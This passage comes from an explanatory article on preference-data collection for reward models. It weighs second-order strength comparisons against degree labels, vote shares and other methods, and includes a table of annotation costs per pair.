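When the researchers randomly reversed some of the second-order labels, the correlations fell, as expected if the comparisons carry information about distance. Accuracy hardly fell, and with one method of choosing the comparisons it rose slightly, which is another sign that accuracy depends little on preference strength.

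Chittepu and colleagues argue that people can compare the strength of two preferences more consistently than they can rate one on a scale. This is plausible because the annotator no longer has to remember what "much" meant in the last batch. But comparing a correction to some code with an improvement to a poem is a strange task, and if the two gaps are similar in size, the answer may be close to random. Westermann's students ordered differences in their own fears, which seems easier, and a third of them still failed the monotonicity test.

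### What each method costs

Reading is probably the largest expense when answers are long, so a simple unit of cost is one person reading one pair. The second-order figure below is for two comparisons per pair, which Chittepu and colleagues used by default. Each comparison requires reading two pairs, so the two comparisons take four readings, and the original choice adds a fifth.

| Method | Readings per pair | Other costs |
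|---|---|---|
| One degree label | 1 | – |
| Average of three or five degree labels | 3 or 5 | – |
| Vote share from ten people | 10 | – |
| Vote share from a language model | 1 | ten model judgements |
| Response time | 1 | recording the time |
| Ensemble of ten reward models | 1 | ten training runs |
| Willingness to pay | 1 | 6–10% more time per label |
| Second-order comparisons | 5 | – |

The cheap methods use one person's judgement of each pair, so their low price understates the cost of a reliable estimate. Asking for willingness to pay costs about as much as collecting one degree label and may be just as noisy. Collecting three amounts per pair would cost about as much as collecting three degree labels, whose average has an estimated reliability of 0.74 in Nvidia's data. For the price of second-order comparisons, a developer could average five degree labels and reach an estimated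 reliability of about 0.83.

Asking people only for votes is hard to justify on cost alone, because every degree label already contains a vote. If ten annotators each say which response is better and whether it is "slightly" or "much" better, the developer gets both the vote share and the degrees without any extra reading. Together, these can distinguish a majority with a mild preference from a minority with a strong one, to the extent that annotators mean the same thing by the words. MultiPref has four choices, four stated degrees and response times for each pair, so researchers could compare these measures without collecting new labels.
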